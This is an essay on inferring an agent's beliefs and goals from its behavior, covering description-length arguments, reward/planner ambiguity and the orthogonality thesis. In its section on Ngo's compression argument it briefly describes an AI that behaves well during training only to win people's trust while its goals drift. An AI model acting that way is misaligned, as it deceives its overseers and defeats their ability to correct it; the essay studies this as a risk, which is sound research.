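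An agent that accepts goals may offer a way around this. The observer could learn the agent's beliefs while it pursues the goals it is given, then leave it alone in various environments and see what it does. This works only if the agent sets its own goals aside in the first stage and keeps the same beliefs in both stages.

### What an agent's behavior leaves open

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that its beliefs have been accurate so far, may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that correctly predicts how two treatments affect its usual patients. Treatment C helps 60% of them and treatment D helps 40%, so the AI prefers C. Only 40% of these patients have healthy blood pressure, but the AI then has to treat people who are also taking a drug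 that gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

Two models fit everything the observer has seen. In one, C would now help 80% of patients and D would help 20%. In the other, C would help 40% and D would help 80%. The models differ only for the patients whose blood pressure was unhealthy. Nobody has seen how those patients respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy, so the AI could have either model, and its past choices don't show which treatment it will now prefer.

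The observer can rule out a treatment if the new conditions were already common enough. Suppose 90% of the usual patients had healthy blood pressure, and C helped 80% of those while D helped 40%. Even in the worst case for C, where it helps none of the remaining 10% and D helps all of them, C would help 72% of patients and D would help 46%, so the AI must prefer C. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, because their observer sees how the agent responds to changes in its environment, whereas the observer in Bellot and colleagues' example has to predict the response.

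Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent is competent at every goal up to a large depth. They study agents that choose actions using only the goal and the current state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any fraction, however small, there is a goal deep enough that the agent's success rate falls below that fraction of the best possible rate. One reason is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each step achieves less than 1% of the best possible rate on a sequence of 500 such steps.

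They therefore test what an agent knows about one transition at a time, such as a push that opens the door. In their test, the robot chooses between having the door open exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. With ten pushes, r + 1 openings are more likely than r only if the door's chance of opening is above (r + 1)/11. A robot that prefers exactly 3 openings to exactly 4 must think this chance is below 0.36. If it also prefers exactly 7 openings to exactly 6, it must think the chance is above 0.64. No single belief about the door could explain both choices, so the robot's policy doesn't determine how likely it thinks the door is to open.

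For transitions that pass the test, Lu and colleagues prove a tighter error bound than Richens and colleagues' at limited depths. For transitions that fail, they show that any consistent model built from the agent's choices must differ from the real environment. But applying the test requires the transition's true probability. The test can show where an agent's behavior fits a known environment, but a failure doesn't show whether the agent has a consistent false belief or no consistent belief at all.

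### Whether the agent has taken on the goal

None of these methods requires looking inside the agent, so an observer could use them on an agent whose weights are secret. But the recovered world model may not correspond to anything inside the agent. The procedure with the door uses only which arm the robot raises for each k, so it would recover the same model if the robot looked up its answers in a table written by an engineer who knew how the door worked. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They also note that an agent that plans badly may know more than an observer can recover from its choices. The recovered beliefs are useful for predicting and interpreting the agent, but they are weaker evidence that it divides into beliefs and goals in the causal sense.

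If the robot wants only praise, and gets praise for completing tasks, it will raise the same arm each time as a robot whose final goal is the task itself. The procedure can therefore reveal an agent's beliefs without revealing its final goals.

It matters more whether the robot cares about anything else that the door affects. Suppose it likes open doors, and it values success twice as much when success comes from the door opening more than k times. With ten pushes it would switch at 8 instead of 7, and the observer would estimate 0.75 instead of 0.65. With 100 pushes it would switch at 72 instead of 70, so the bias would shrink to 0.02. The theorem already allows for this kind of preference, because the robot still achieves at least half of the best possible success rate.

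A preference that depends on every opening can lead to exactly the same choices as a false belief. Suppose the robot knows that the door opens 70% of the time, but it multiplies the value it places on completing the task by 4/7 each time the door opens and by 2 each time a push fails. Since 0.7 · 4/7 = 0.4 and 0.3 · 2 = 0.6, it will make the same choices at every depth as a robot that cares only about completing the task and thinks the door opens 40% of the time. An observer who knew how often the door opens could see that the robot often failed, but couldn't tell whether a false belief or a dislike of open doors was the cause.

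To recover the agent's beliefs, the observer has to assume that the agent cares only about whether it achieves the goal. This assumption takes the place of state-independent utility. It is plausible for a simulated agent built only to achieve its goal, but less plausible for an assistant whose training has given it other preferences, such as a reluctance to cause harm, since these could affect how it chooses to complete a task.

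If an agent has one fixed goal, the observer can't vary the goal. AlphaZero, for example, can't be given the goal of losing a rook. MuZero's learned model may be wrong about anything that didn't affect its score. The observer can still vary the environment. If the fixed goal is known and the agent adapts well to the changes, the observer may be able to use Richens and Everitt's theorem to recover the agent's model.

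The observer could also reward the agent for achieving other goals by giving it more of what it already wants. A reward for having the door open more than seven times is a bet on the door, so it reveals the agent's beliefs only if the reward is worth the same to the agent however often the door opens. The wife's insurance didn't meet this condition, because a dollar was worth more to her if her husband recovered.

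## Whether the shortest description of an agent singles out one split

The methods for recovering beliefs from choices all need an assumption about the particular agent, such as that it cares only about achieving the goal it has accepted. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Using the same rule to choose between two splits that fit the same choices might remove the need for an assumption about the particular agent.

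The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object. A thousand 9s have a short description because a program can print the digit in a loop. A thousand random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves, which take about 3,300 bits. For agents, the proposal is to prefer the split into beliefs and goals that gives the shortest program for reproducing the agent's behavior.

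Description length depends on the programming language. A program in one language can include a translator for another, so switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Someone could design a language in which a single 0 stands for their preferred explanation of an agent. A difference of a few bits between two splits therefore gives little reason to prefer the shorter one.

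### Real patterns and natural contents

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a philosophical basis for judging descriptions by how much they compress. Dennett uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid. Someone who tracks the gliders can predict what the grid will do using far fewer bits than someone who lists every cell. Dennett argues that this saving makes the gliders real patterns, and that beliefs and desires are real in the same way because they let us predict people without tracking their neurons.

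This is a good reason to describe April and Autumn as having beliefs and desires at all, but it helps less in choosing between two sets that predict equally well. Dennett accepts that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person with about equal success, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them right.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis observed that an interpreter can distort someone's beliefs and desires in offsetting ways and still fit their behavior equally well, so he wanted a stricter standard. Part of his remedy was that some contents are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be what a person is thinking about. Someone who runs from a tiger is probably afraid of tigers, not of animals that look like tigers from a distance. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the orthodox interpretation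 of how Lewis used this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a more basic objection, that calling some properties more natural projects human concerns onto the world.

Even if some contents are more natural than others, this doesn't settle what the wife believes about her husband. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 are both about his recovery, so neither has the more natural content. The 0.90 figure is doubtful because deriving it requires assuming that she would value money equally whether or not he recovered. Lewis also required interpreters to attribute reasonable attitudes to people. This helps here, but it relies on knowledge of what wives tend to care about rather than on simplicity.

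### Moving the prior into the utilities

Suppose someone bets on tomorrow's weather, and a dollar is worth the same to them whatever the weather. They give sun a probability of 0.5, cloud 0.3 and rain 0.2. We can rescale this split to make all three states equally likely. With n states, each new probability is 1/n, so we multiply the utilities in state s by n · p(s), here three times the old probability.

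| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Original utility of a dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| New utility of a dollar | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Like any rescaling, this one leaves every bet's expected utility unchanged. But the new probabilities contain no information about the bettor, because the utilities now contain all of it.

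Switching to the new split barely shortens the description. If each number takes 10 bits, the three original probabilities take 20, because the third follows from the other two. The three new utilities also take 20, because they must average 1. In general, a program can produce the new split by running the program for the old one and then following the same short instructions for multiplying and dividing. If those instructions take 60 bits, the new description is at most 60 bits longer than the old one, however many states the agent distinguishes.

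A program can also reverse the change if the original utilities didn't depend on the state. The average of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 is 1, the original utility of a dollar, and dividing each new utility by 3 gives the original probabilities. The two descriptions therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

If the original utilities did depend on the state, the rescaled description can be shorter than the true one. In the drug trial example, the wife's probability of her husband's recovery was 0.10, and a dollar was worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered. That description takes two numbers, but her choices about insurance depend only on the product of her odds and this ratio, 1/9 · 81 = 9. We can therefore describe the same choices with one number, a 0.90 probability of recovery, if we make a dollar worth the same in both states. If she really holds the belief the trial revealed, the shorter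 description is wrong about her in the causal sense.

Scoring the two parts separately gives an answer only after someone decides which part should be simple. If each bit in the utilities counts twice as much as a bit in the probabilities, the rule selects the weather bettor's original split. If bits in the probabilities count more, it selects the equal probabilities. In the example of the wife, the first rule gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.50, and neither gives 0.10. The first rule amounts to Savage's assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state, and it has the same problem with units. In the example of the two currencies, a language with a short name for home coins would favor a probability of 1/2 for the event, while one with a short name for foreign coins would favor 1/3.

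Counting bits doesn't settle the split when we look inside the agent, either. Suppose researchers found 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stored together in the bettor's brain. A program that output them as probabilities would be only one instruction shorter than one that multiplied them by three and output them as utilities. Where the numbers are stored, and what else in the brain uses them, would be much better evidence than those few bits.

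### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest description does not solve a related problem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that connects what the person wants to what they do, including biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

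Without further assumptions, a person's policy π is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. An AI that tried to serve the person without such assumptions could do great harm. According to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017), for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst-case loss.

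In many problems of this kind, a preference for simple explanations restores some ability to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it may not do so here. Consider someone who drinks coffee every morning but would rather not depend on it. Three other pairs produce exactly the same behavior:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces their actual behavior whatever they want.
- The person wants only to do what they in fact do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
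- The person wants to avoid doing what they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs have short descriptions. Given the simplest pair of any kind that produces the person's policy, a program can apply that pair's planner to its reward function to get the policy, then build any of the three from the policy with a few more instructions. So in any language that can express those instructions briefly, each degenerate pair is at most a constant longer than the simplest pair.

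A fourth alternative keeps all the detail of the intended explanation but reverses the reward. Let −p be the planner that does, when given −R, whatever the planner p does when given R. Pairing −p with −R takes only a few more bits to describe than pairing p with R. On this account, the coffee drinker wants the opposite of everything we thought they wanted and is systematically bad at getting it.

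Rescaling can't change an agent's goals this much, because it only multiplies utilities by positive numbers. If the weather bettor prefers $10 to $5 on a sunny day, they still do after rescaling. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is wider because they allow for agents that choose irrationally.

Their split also differs from the one between beliefs and goals, because it puts a person's beliefs in the planner, together with the person's biases and methods of search. An observer who found the right reward function and planner would still have to separate the beliefs from the rest of the planner.

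A poker example in the paper's appendix combines the two problems. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she is probably ahead because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the tens because he is so confident. The second explanation reverses her reward and changes her belief about Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann write both versions of Alice as short programs of almost the same length.

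If Alice chooses rationally, we could learn what she wants by showing her Bob's cards and watching her next decision. But the observer is already assumed to know what she would do in every situation, and the degenerate pairs fit all of that behavior too.

They also consider other ways of measuring simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its input, which takes no longer to run than the person's policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors the pair in which the person wants nothing, while limiting only the planner's favors the pair in which the person wants to do whatever they do. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow others that divide the policy arbitrarily, with half of it in the planner and half in the reward function.

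### Whether the intended pair could still be the shortest

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but they don't show that the intended pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give some informal arguments. One is that the intended pair has to specify a person's biases precisely. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences. Another argument is that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

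One critic replies that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complex. Human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might work by computing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, since they have to generate the policy first. The critic adds that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, because we could also describe the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

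Armstrong answers that the intended pair determines both the person's behavior and how far each action falls short of what they want. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about that shortfall, because in the first two the person always acts perfectly, and in the third they always act as badly as possible. The intended pair must therefore have a longer description unless there is a simple way to work out the person's biases from their behavior, and nobody has found one.

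The critic's point is still logically valid. If the shortest program for the behavior contains the intended planner and reward, it supplies the biases without adding length. Failing to find such a program is weak evidence that none exists, because there is no general method for finding shortest programs. A reviewer of an earlier draft for NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, also said that the paper needed to justify its assumption about the complexity of biases and to limit the size of the constants, and later found the explanation of the first point convincing. But the shortest program for human behavior might have many parts and no clear division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to decide which parts an AI should respect and which it should try to improve on.

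The reversed pair is a problem whichever side is right. Suppose the intended pair is the shortest and its reverse is three bits longer. The usual prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the intended pair is eight times as probable as its reverse. That is a narrow margin for ruling out that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and it might disappear if the descriptions were written in another reasonable language.

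In physics, nothing practical depends on such near-ties. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, so an engineer could use either. But two accounts of what a person wants can predict the same behavior and still lead an AI to do opposite things. A comment on the essay gives the example of an AI that concludes that people really want heroin and are mistaken in not trying it.

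The essay distinguishes this use of Occam's razor from using it to choose between theories that agree so far but could differ about future observations. Simplicity is much more helpful in the second case. Suppose someone says they care about the poor, but gives little, and only in public. They might care about the poor with several special exceptions, or they might want to look generous. The second explanation is simpler, and we can test it by offering an anonymous way to give.

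### Goals defined by description length

Some researchers use description length to define what an agent wants. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, considers worlds like the Game of Life, where nothing marks some groups of cells as agents. For a structure str and a utility function u, Oesterheld applies Bayes's rule:

P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str).

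P(u) is higher for utility functions u with shorter descriptions. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser trying to maximize u would pick this structure. That probability is low if many other structures would serve u equally well. Entropy, for example, tends to increase whatever a structure does, so the low probability keeps the method from concluding that everything wants to increase it.

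Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and says that in a purely physical world an object's true intentions "do not really exist". The structure's welfare is therefore an average over all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids choosing a single utility function, but a reversed or rescaled one that gets a high probability would also count toward the average.

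Others have used similar priors to ask whether something has goals at all. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent, which mostly acts to maximize some utility function, with the hypothesis that it is just a device. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* compares the length of a description of an agent's behavior with the length of a utility function that the behavior maximizes. The utility function never has to be more than a constant longer, because it can just reward that behavior. It can be much shorter when a complicated set of reactions serves one simple goal.

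Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a plan for an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them. In an informal version of the plan, the probability that an agent has utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / (share of random policies that do at least as well by U as the agent's own),

where K(U) is the description length of U. A utility function is therefore probable if it is simple and the agent is unusually good at maximizing it.

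The result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices and its policy can be described in 200 bits. Consider a utility function that is 1 for doing exactly what this agent does and 0 for anything else. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, only one random policy in 2^1000 matches the agent's, so this useless utility function gets a weight of 2^(1000−200), or 2^800. If as many as one random policy in 2^600 did as well as the agent on a sensible goal that takes 50 bits to describe, that goal would get a lower weight, 2^(600−50), or 2^550.

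Giving simple policies a higher probability of being drawn solves this problem. An exact match then has a probability of about 2^(−200), which cancels the 200 bits and leaves the useless function with a weight of about 1. The sensible goal can outweigh it only if matching the agent's performance requires a policy more complex than the goal. This will rarely happen if complexity counts only length, because "do whatever best achieves this goal" describes an excellent policy in only slightly more bits than the goal. One of Kosoy's measures therefore also counts computing time and memory. Playing chess well takes a great deal of computation or stored knowledge, even though the rules and the goal of checkmate are short to describe.

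These repairs help to identify agents and exclude contrived goals, but they don't separate beliefs from utilities. The formula above has no term for the agent's beliefs. If an observer used it to judge the weather bettor while thinking sun, cloud and rain equally likely, the best-fitting utilities would be 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 per dollar. The observer would mistake the bettor's different opinion about the weather for a preference for money on sunny days. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives a similar example, in which an observer who knows only Newtonian physics watches an agent build quantum computers. The agent would seem to have a very specific liking for certain arrangements of matter.

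Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence includes a prior as well as a utility function. Roughly, it measures how much more complex a policy must be than the prior and utility function together to do as well as the agent. It counts the utility function's complexity and the prior's divergence from a standard simplicity prior, so rescaling can change the total. But this is another decision about how much each part should count. Kosoy also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions, in the sense that if two pairs explain such an agent, the best policy for one also does well under the other. Rescaled pairs always meet this condition because they rank all policies identically. The conjecture could therefore be true, in some corrected form, without singling out one split.

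### Compressing behavior across many tasks

One kind of choice may provide too little data to compress. Suppose someone assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three kinds of weather, which affect their choices in ten areas of life. In each area, they value prizes 1, 2 or 3 times as much depending on the weather. Their choices in each area reveal only the products of probability and value. Listing these products separately takes 20 bits per area, or 200 in all. But the probabilities are a common factor in all ten areas. Storing them once takes 20 bits, and the ten sets of multipliers take about 5 bits each, for a total of about 70.

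Compression has now separated a factor that affects the person's behavior in every area from what is particular to each area. The common factor could be a belief about the weather, but the person could also think sun, cloud and rain equally likely and care about what happens in them in a ratio of 5 to 3 to 2, whatever the area. A program would store that ratio once too, so the total would still be about 70 bits. The common factor could also combine belief and preference, if the person gave sun a probability of 33%, cloud 40% and rain 27%, and enjoyed everything twice as much in the sun.

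The same is true of the wife's case. Suppose that, unlike money, most other things are worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers. Her choices about them would then fit a probability of 0.10, and only her choices about money would need the extra factor of 81. But we could also give her a probability of 0.90 and say that everything except money is worth 81 times as much to her if he stays paralyzed. This description also needs to include the factor only once. Both descriptions separate money from everything else, and the second is absurd because of what we know about people, not because of its length.

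Adding more people also doesn't show whether the common factor is a belief or a preference. If a thousand people act on the same factor, a program can store it once for all of them, but a shared factor isn't reliably a belief, because people share many tastes, such as a liking for sugar, and disagree about many facts. Adding choices made after a weather forecast helps a little more. The forecast changes the factor in all ten areas at once, and the change behaves like a change of belief, but the original factor could still be partly a preference.

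Compressing the person's choices together with a record of the weather helps most. If half of all days are sunny, 30% cloudy and 20% rainy, a program can store these numbers once and use them for both the weather and the person, which saves 20 bits. With thousands of states, the saving would be far larger than any constant. Someone who cared about each kind of weather in exact proportion to how often it occurs would be a strange coincidence, so a close match is a good reason to call the factor a belief. This reasoning assumes that beliefs tend to match the world and preferences don't. It also can't be used to identify the beliefs of someone who is wrong about the weather, because their factor matches nothing in the record.

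## Claims that an AI's goals contain factual knowledge

An observer can compress a record of someone's choices, and an agent can also compress what it stores. In 2024 Richard Ngo, who works on AI alignment, set out an argument that this would simplify an AI's goals as well as its picture of the world. It has three steps:

1. Intelligent agents find patterns and store those in place of raw detail. As AIs become more intelligent, there will be strong pressure on their representations to become more compressed.
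2. The goals that are simplest to represent are ones an agent can score by adding up many small, separate pieces across a huge region. Filling the universe with molecules of a certain shape would be an example.
3. If AIs' goals become simpler along with everything else they represent, they will drift toward goals like this one, which people would find worthless.

Penalizing bad behavior in training might not prevent this, because an AI that knew it was in training might behave well just to win people's trust. Its behavior would then depend very little on its goals, so a training process that favors simple networks could simplify those goals further.

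Ngo was reconstructing Eliezer Yudkowsky's views, and wrote that he didn't claim the argument was novel or that he endorsed it. In a follow-up, he weakened its first step with the example of a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory. The ranger could in principle forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but remembering them is quicker, so the theory organizes the ranger's knowledge without shrinking it. Ngo also thought that AIs might sacrifice some of their intelligence to keep their existing goals, which he found a compelling reason for doubt.

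The argument works only if the pressure to compress concepts also applies to goals. A commenter objected that only the AI's description of the world gets compressed, while its goal is reinterpreted in the new terms. Ngo replied that he didn't see "a fully clean distinction between goal representations and belief/concept representations". He thought wanting something as a means was much like believing it would help, and wanting something for its own sake was roughly like having a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, though he left "good" vague.

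This argument is convincing for means but less so for final goals. The household robot's view that tea is good is a belief because evidence that its owner dislikes tea would count against it. If no evidence could count for or against the claim that something is good, calling the desire for that thing a belief only renames the desire.

### Even numbers and the edge of the earth

The same commenter imagined an AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. A more intelligent version might represent its goal as picking an even number, which takes fewer bits, but the same five numbers satisfy it. Another commenter separated the function that turns observations into features, such as "dog", from the function that scores those features. Compressing the first doesn't have to simplify the second. Someone else pointed out that dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled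 animals, and people more complex ones than dogs, because more intelligent agents can represent more things.

Ngo's counterexample is a person who thinks the earth is flat and wants to reach its edge. If this person learned that the earth is round, they could keep exactly the same goal only by maintaining an elaborate fiction in which the laws of physics are wrong and all photographs from space are fake. Ngo expects them to adopt a simpler goal instead, such as going into space, reaching the poles or pushing the frontiers of exploration.

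The two examples are compatible. The rule about even numbers agrees with the list on every number from 1 to 10, but if the AI later has to choose from the numbers up to 20, the rule allows 12 and the list doesn't. So compressing a goal can change how it applies to new cases without changing how it applies to familiar ones. The traveler has a harder problem. No place on a round earth satisfies the old goal, so it has to change, but the facts don't determine which of the three replacements is right. They also don't show that a more intelligent agent's goals will be simpler overall.

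Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) goes further and treats a goal as the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Someone designing a cathedral may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but no idea how to score every other possible cathedral. If Ngo is right, a goal can be as detailed as a belief. A blueprint and a survey of the finished building can also contain the same kinds of detail, but if they disagree, the builder may have made a mistake even though the survey is accurate.

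### Four things the claim can mean

The claim that an AI's goals contain knowledge may just mean that it took knowledge to form the concepts in which they are stated. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* (2026) gives the example of a worm with 302 neurons, which can't want a job because it has no concept of one. In this sense, the claim is true even if an agent's beliefs and utilities are completely separate, since utilities still have to attach to outcomes described in some way. We could support it by disrupting a concept and checking whether the AI gets worse at both making predictions and pursuing its goals. For example, an AI that wants to protect coral should get worse at protecting it and at predicting where it grows if it can no longer tell coral from rock. But having a concept isn't the same as believing a fact, since someone can want to see a unicorn without believing that there are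 any.

The claim may instead be about things an AI wants only as means. Suppose an AI's final goal is to keep a website running, and it wants to make a backup every hour because it thinks the disk is failing. If we count this want as one of its goals, its goals depend on a fact about the disk. If we count only final goals, the fact belongs to its beliefs. We could test whether the want depends on the fact by showing the AI that someone has replaced the disk and seeing whether it stops making hourly backups. A chess program's preference for rooks is knowledge in the same sense, and it belongs to the program's goals only if we count the program's value function as one of them.

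A goal can also carry information about the environment that shaped it, as a lock carries information about its key. If a lock has five pins, each set to one of ten heights, there are 100,000 possible keys. Someone who takes the lock apart can work out which key fits, which is about 17 bits of information, but the lock has no beliefs about keys. Similarly, people's liking for sugar is evidence that their ancestors benefited from seeking it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines those values.

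The claim that an AI's goals contain factual knowledge assumes a division between beliefs and goals only in that we have to identify a goal before we can ask what we can learn from it. We could test the claim by training agents in many environments and checking whether someone told only the agents' goals could guess the environments better than chance. The simulated bird's reward for novelty would pass, since it is a clue that the worms moved around. But the observer also needs to know how goals form. Someone who had never heard of natural selection would learn little about the past from a liking for sugar.

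The strongest claim is that an agent's goals can contain a fact that its beliefs lack. This requires a split in the causal sense, with separate internal states for beliefs and goals. Suppose designers make a mushroom-gathering robot dislike red mushrooms because they know that red ones are poisonous. We could offer the robot a reward for collecting poisonous mushrooms for a laboratory. If it chose among the colors at random, even when the reward easily outweighed its dislike, that would suggest that its beliefs didn't include the fact that red mushrooms are poisonous.

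The robot's dislike of red mushrooms might carry information about their danger only in the way a lock carries information about the shape of its key. To show that the robot holds the danger as a fact, we would want to see the dislike weaken when the robot gets evidence that red mushrooms are safe. But a state that responds to evidence in this way is behaving like a belief, even if the robot can't use it for any other purpose. So evidence that an agent treats something in its goals as a fact is also evidence that we should count it among the agent's beliefs.

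The robot could also learn from its own dislikes. Suppose it knows that one kind of mushroom in ten is poisonous, and that its designers made it dislike 80% of the poisonous kinds and, by mistake, 20% of the safe ones. If it notices that it dislikes a new kind, its probability that the mushroom is poisonous should rise from 10% to

(0.1 · 0.8) / (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2) ≈ 31%.

The robot now has a belief that it lacked before, although its goals haven't changed.

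### Whether intelligence and final goals can vary independently

These claims bear on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Arbital's entry *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that agents with any such combination can exist, from a strong form, that they involve "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many, so an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning.

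Arbital also appeals to David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. We can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether it would be better to go outside, so two agents could agree about every such fact and still rank outcomes differently. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that this argument seems strong for an agent's final goal but finds it weak for how the agent pursues it.

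In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but says it is false if "taken literally". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals.

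The worm is therefore a counterexample only to the literal version of the thesis. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* concludes from the worm that the thesis is false, but a commenter replied that the strong form already allows for the difficulty of a goal's concepts. The post also argues that even a superintelligence would be smaller than the world, so some concepts would never fit in it. Armstrong excludes goals that are too complex to use, which seems to cover those cases too.

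An AI's knowledge of how to achieve its goals is compatible with the thesis, and defenders of the thesis rely on such knowledge. Arbital's paperclip maximizer does scientific research because it expects research to lead to more paperclips, without needing to value science for its own sake.

Whether information about an agent's origins conflicts with the orthogonality thesis depends on whether the thesis is about possible agents or likely ones. Suppose a training process produces 50 more intelligent agents, of which 40 want A and 10 want B, and 50 less intelligent agents, of which 10 want A and 40 want B. Every combination is possible, but learning that an agent is one of the more intelligent ones raises the probability that it wants A from 50% to 80%. Ngo holds that the thesis was always about "what agents were possible, not which were likely", so he sees no conflict with his argument. His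 critic complained that the name is misleading because "orthogonal" suggests variables that are statistically unrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise objects to moving from the claim about possibility to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist but doubts that realistic training and competition would produce one. The essay argues that such an agent would have to keep translating its goal back into the everyday concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and that it would lose to agents that valued intelligence itself. This view would lose support, it adds, if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts. A critic replied that competition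 obviously makes some goals more likely than others, but that the orthogonality thesis concerns what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design. This reply defends the thesis, but predicting what an AI will want requires knowing which goals are likely.

If an agent held facts only in its goals, replacing its goals would remove the facts. The mushroom robot would no longer avoid poison if its designers replaced its dislikes with a desire for rare mushrooms. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a similar problem in learned policies, which may work very badly if the reward changes, whereas an agent with a separate world model, planner and reward function can have any of them replaced. This conflicts with the idea that every agent could easily take on any goal, but not with Arbital's version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that for each goal, some possible agent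 can pursue it, and allows that particular designs may not be so flexible.

Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects more broadly to the strong form, arguing that agents don't neatly divide into beliefs that change with intelligence and values that don't. One of Taylor's arguments is that beliefs depend on intelligence, and rescaling can move complexity from beliefs to utilities without changing behavior, so utilities probably depend on intelligence too. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it fails for an agent that updates by Bayes's rule. For example, when the wife saw the scan, the probabilities changed in both descriptions of her, but the utilities did not.

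Taylor's argument about concepts is stronger. An agent that becomes more intelligent may replace the concepts its goals were stated in, and the new concepts may not just add detail to the old ones. Relativity, for instance, doesn't just add detail to Newton's physics, so translating between them involves some distortion. If this is common, some goals will be harder for more intelligent agents to keep, contrary to the strong form. Wei Dai replied that a general algorithm might carry goals from one set of concepts to another, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence against it. Taylor answered that we could try to minimize the distortion, but that choosing how to measure it seems "more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to". The traveler's choice between space and the poles seems to be a matter of preference in the same way.

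### Correcting beliefs while respecting values

Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* discusses a plan to correct people's beliefs but respect their values. This plan can give opposite results depending on how a person is divided into beliefs and values. For example, the wife is indifferent to an insurance policy that leaves her $10,000 worse off if her husband recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. Both descriptions in the table below fit her indifference.

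Suppose the AI knows that his chance is really 50%. If it puts that figure into both descriptions without changing the utilities, the descriptions no longer agree.

| Original description | Value of the policy after correction | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, dollar worth 81 times as much if he recovers | 0.5 · 90,000 − 0.5 · 81 · 10,000 = −360,000 | Decline |
| 90% chance, dollar worth the same either way | 0.5 · 90,000 − 0.5 · 10,000 = 40,000 | Buy |

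Once the AI has put the same 50% into both descriptions, nothing cancels the difference in utilities.

Showing her evidence is safer than replacing her probability. Suppose she sees a scan result that is nine times as likely if her husband will recover as if he won't. Her probability rises from 10% to 50% under the first description and from 90% to about 99% under the second, and both then predict that she will decline the policy. The two descriptions also make the same prediction if the AI can tell her for certain whether he will recover. So this ambiguity matters when an AI overwrites beliefs but leaves some uncertainty.

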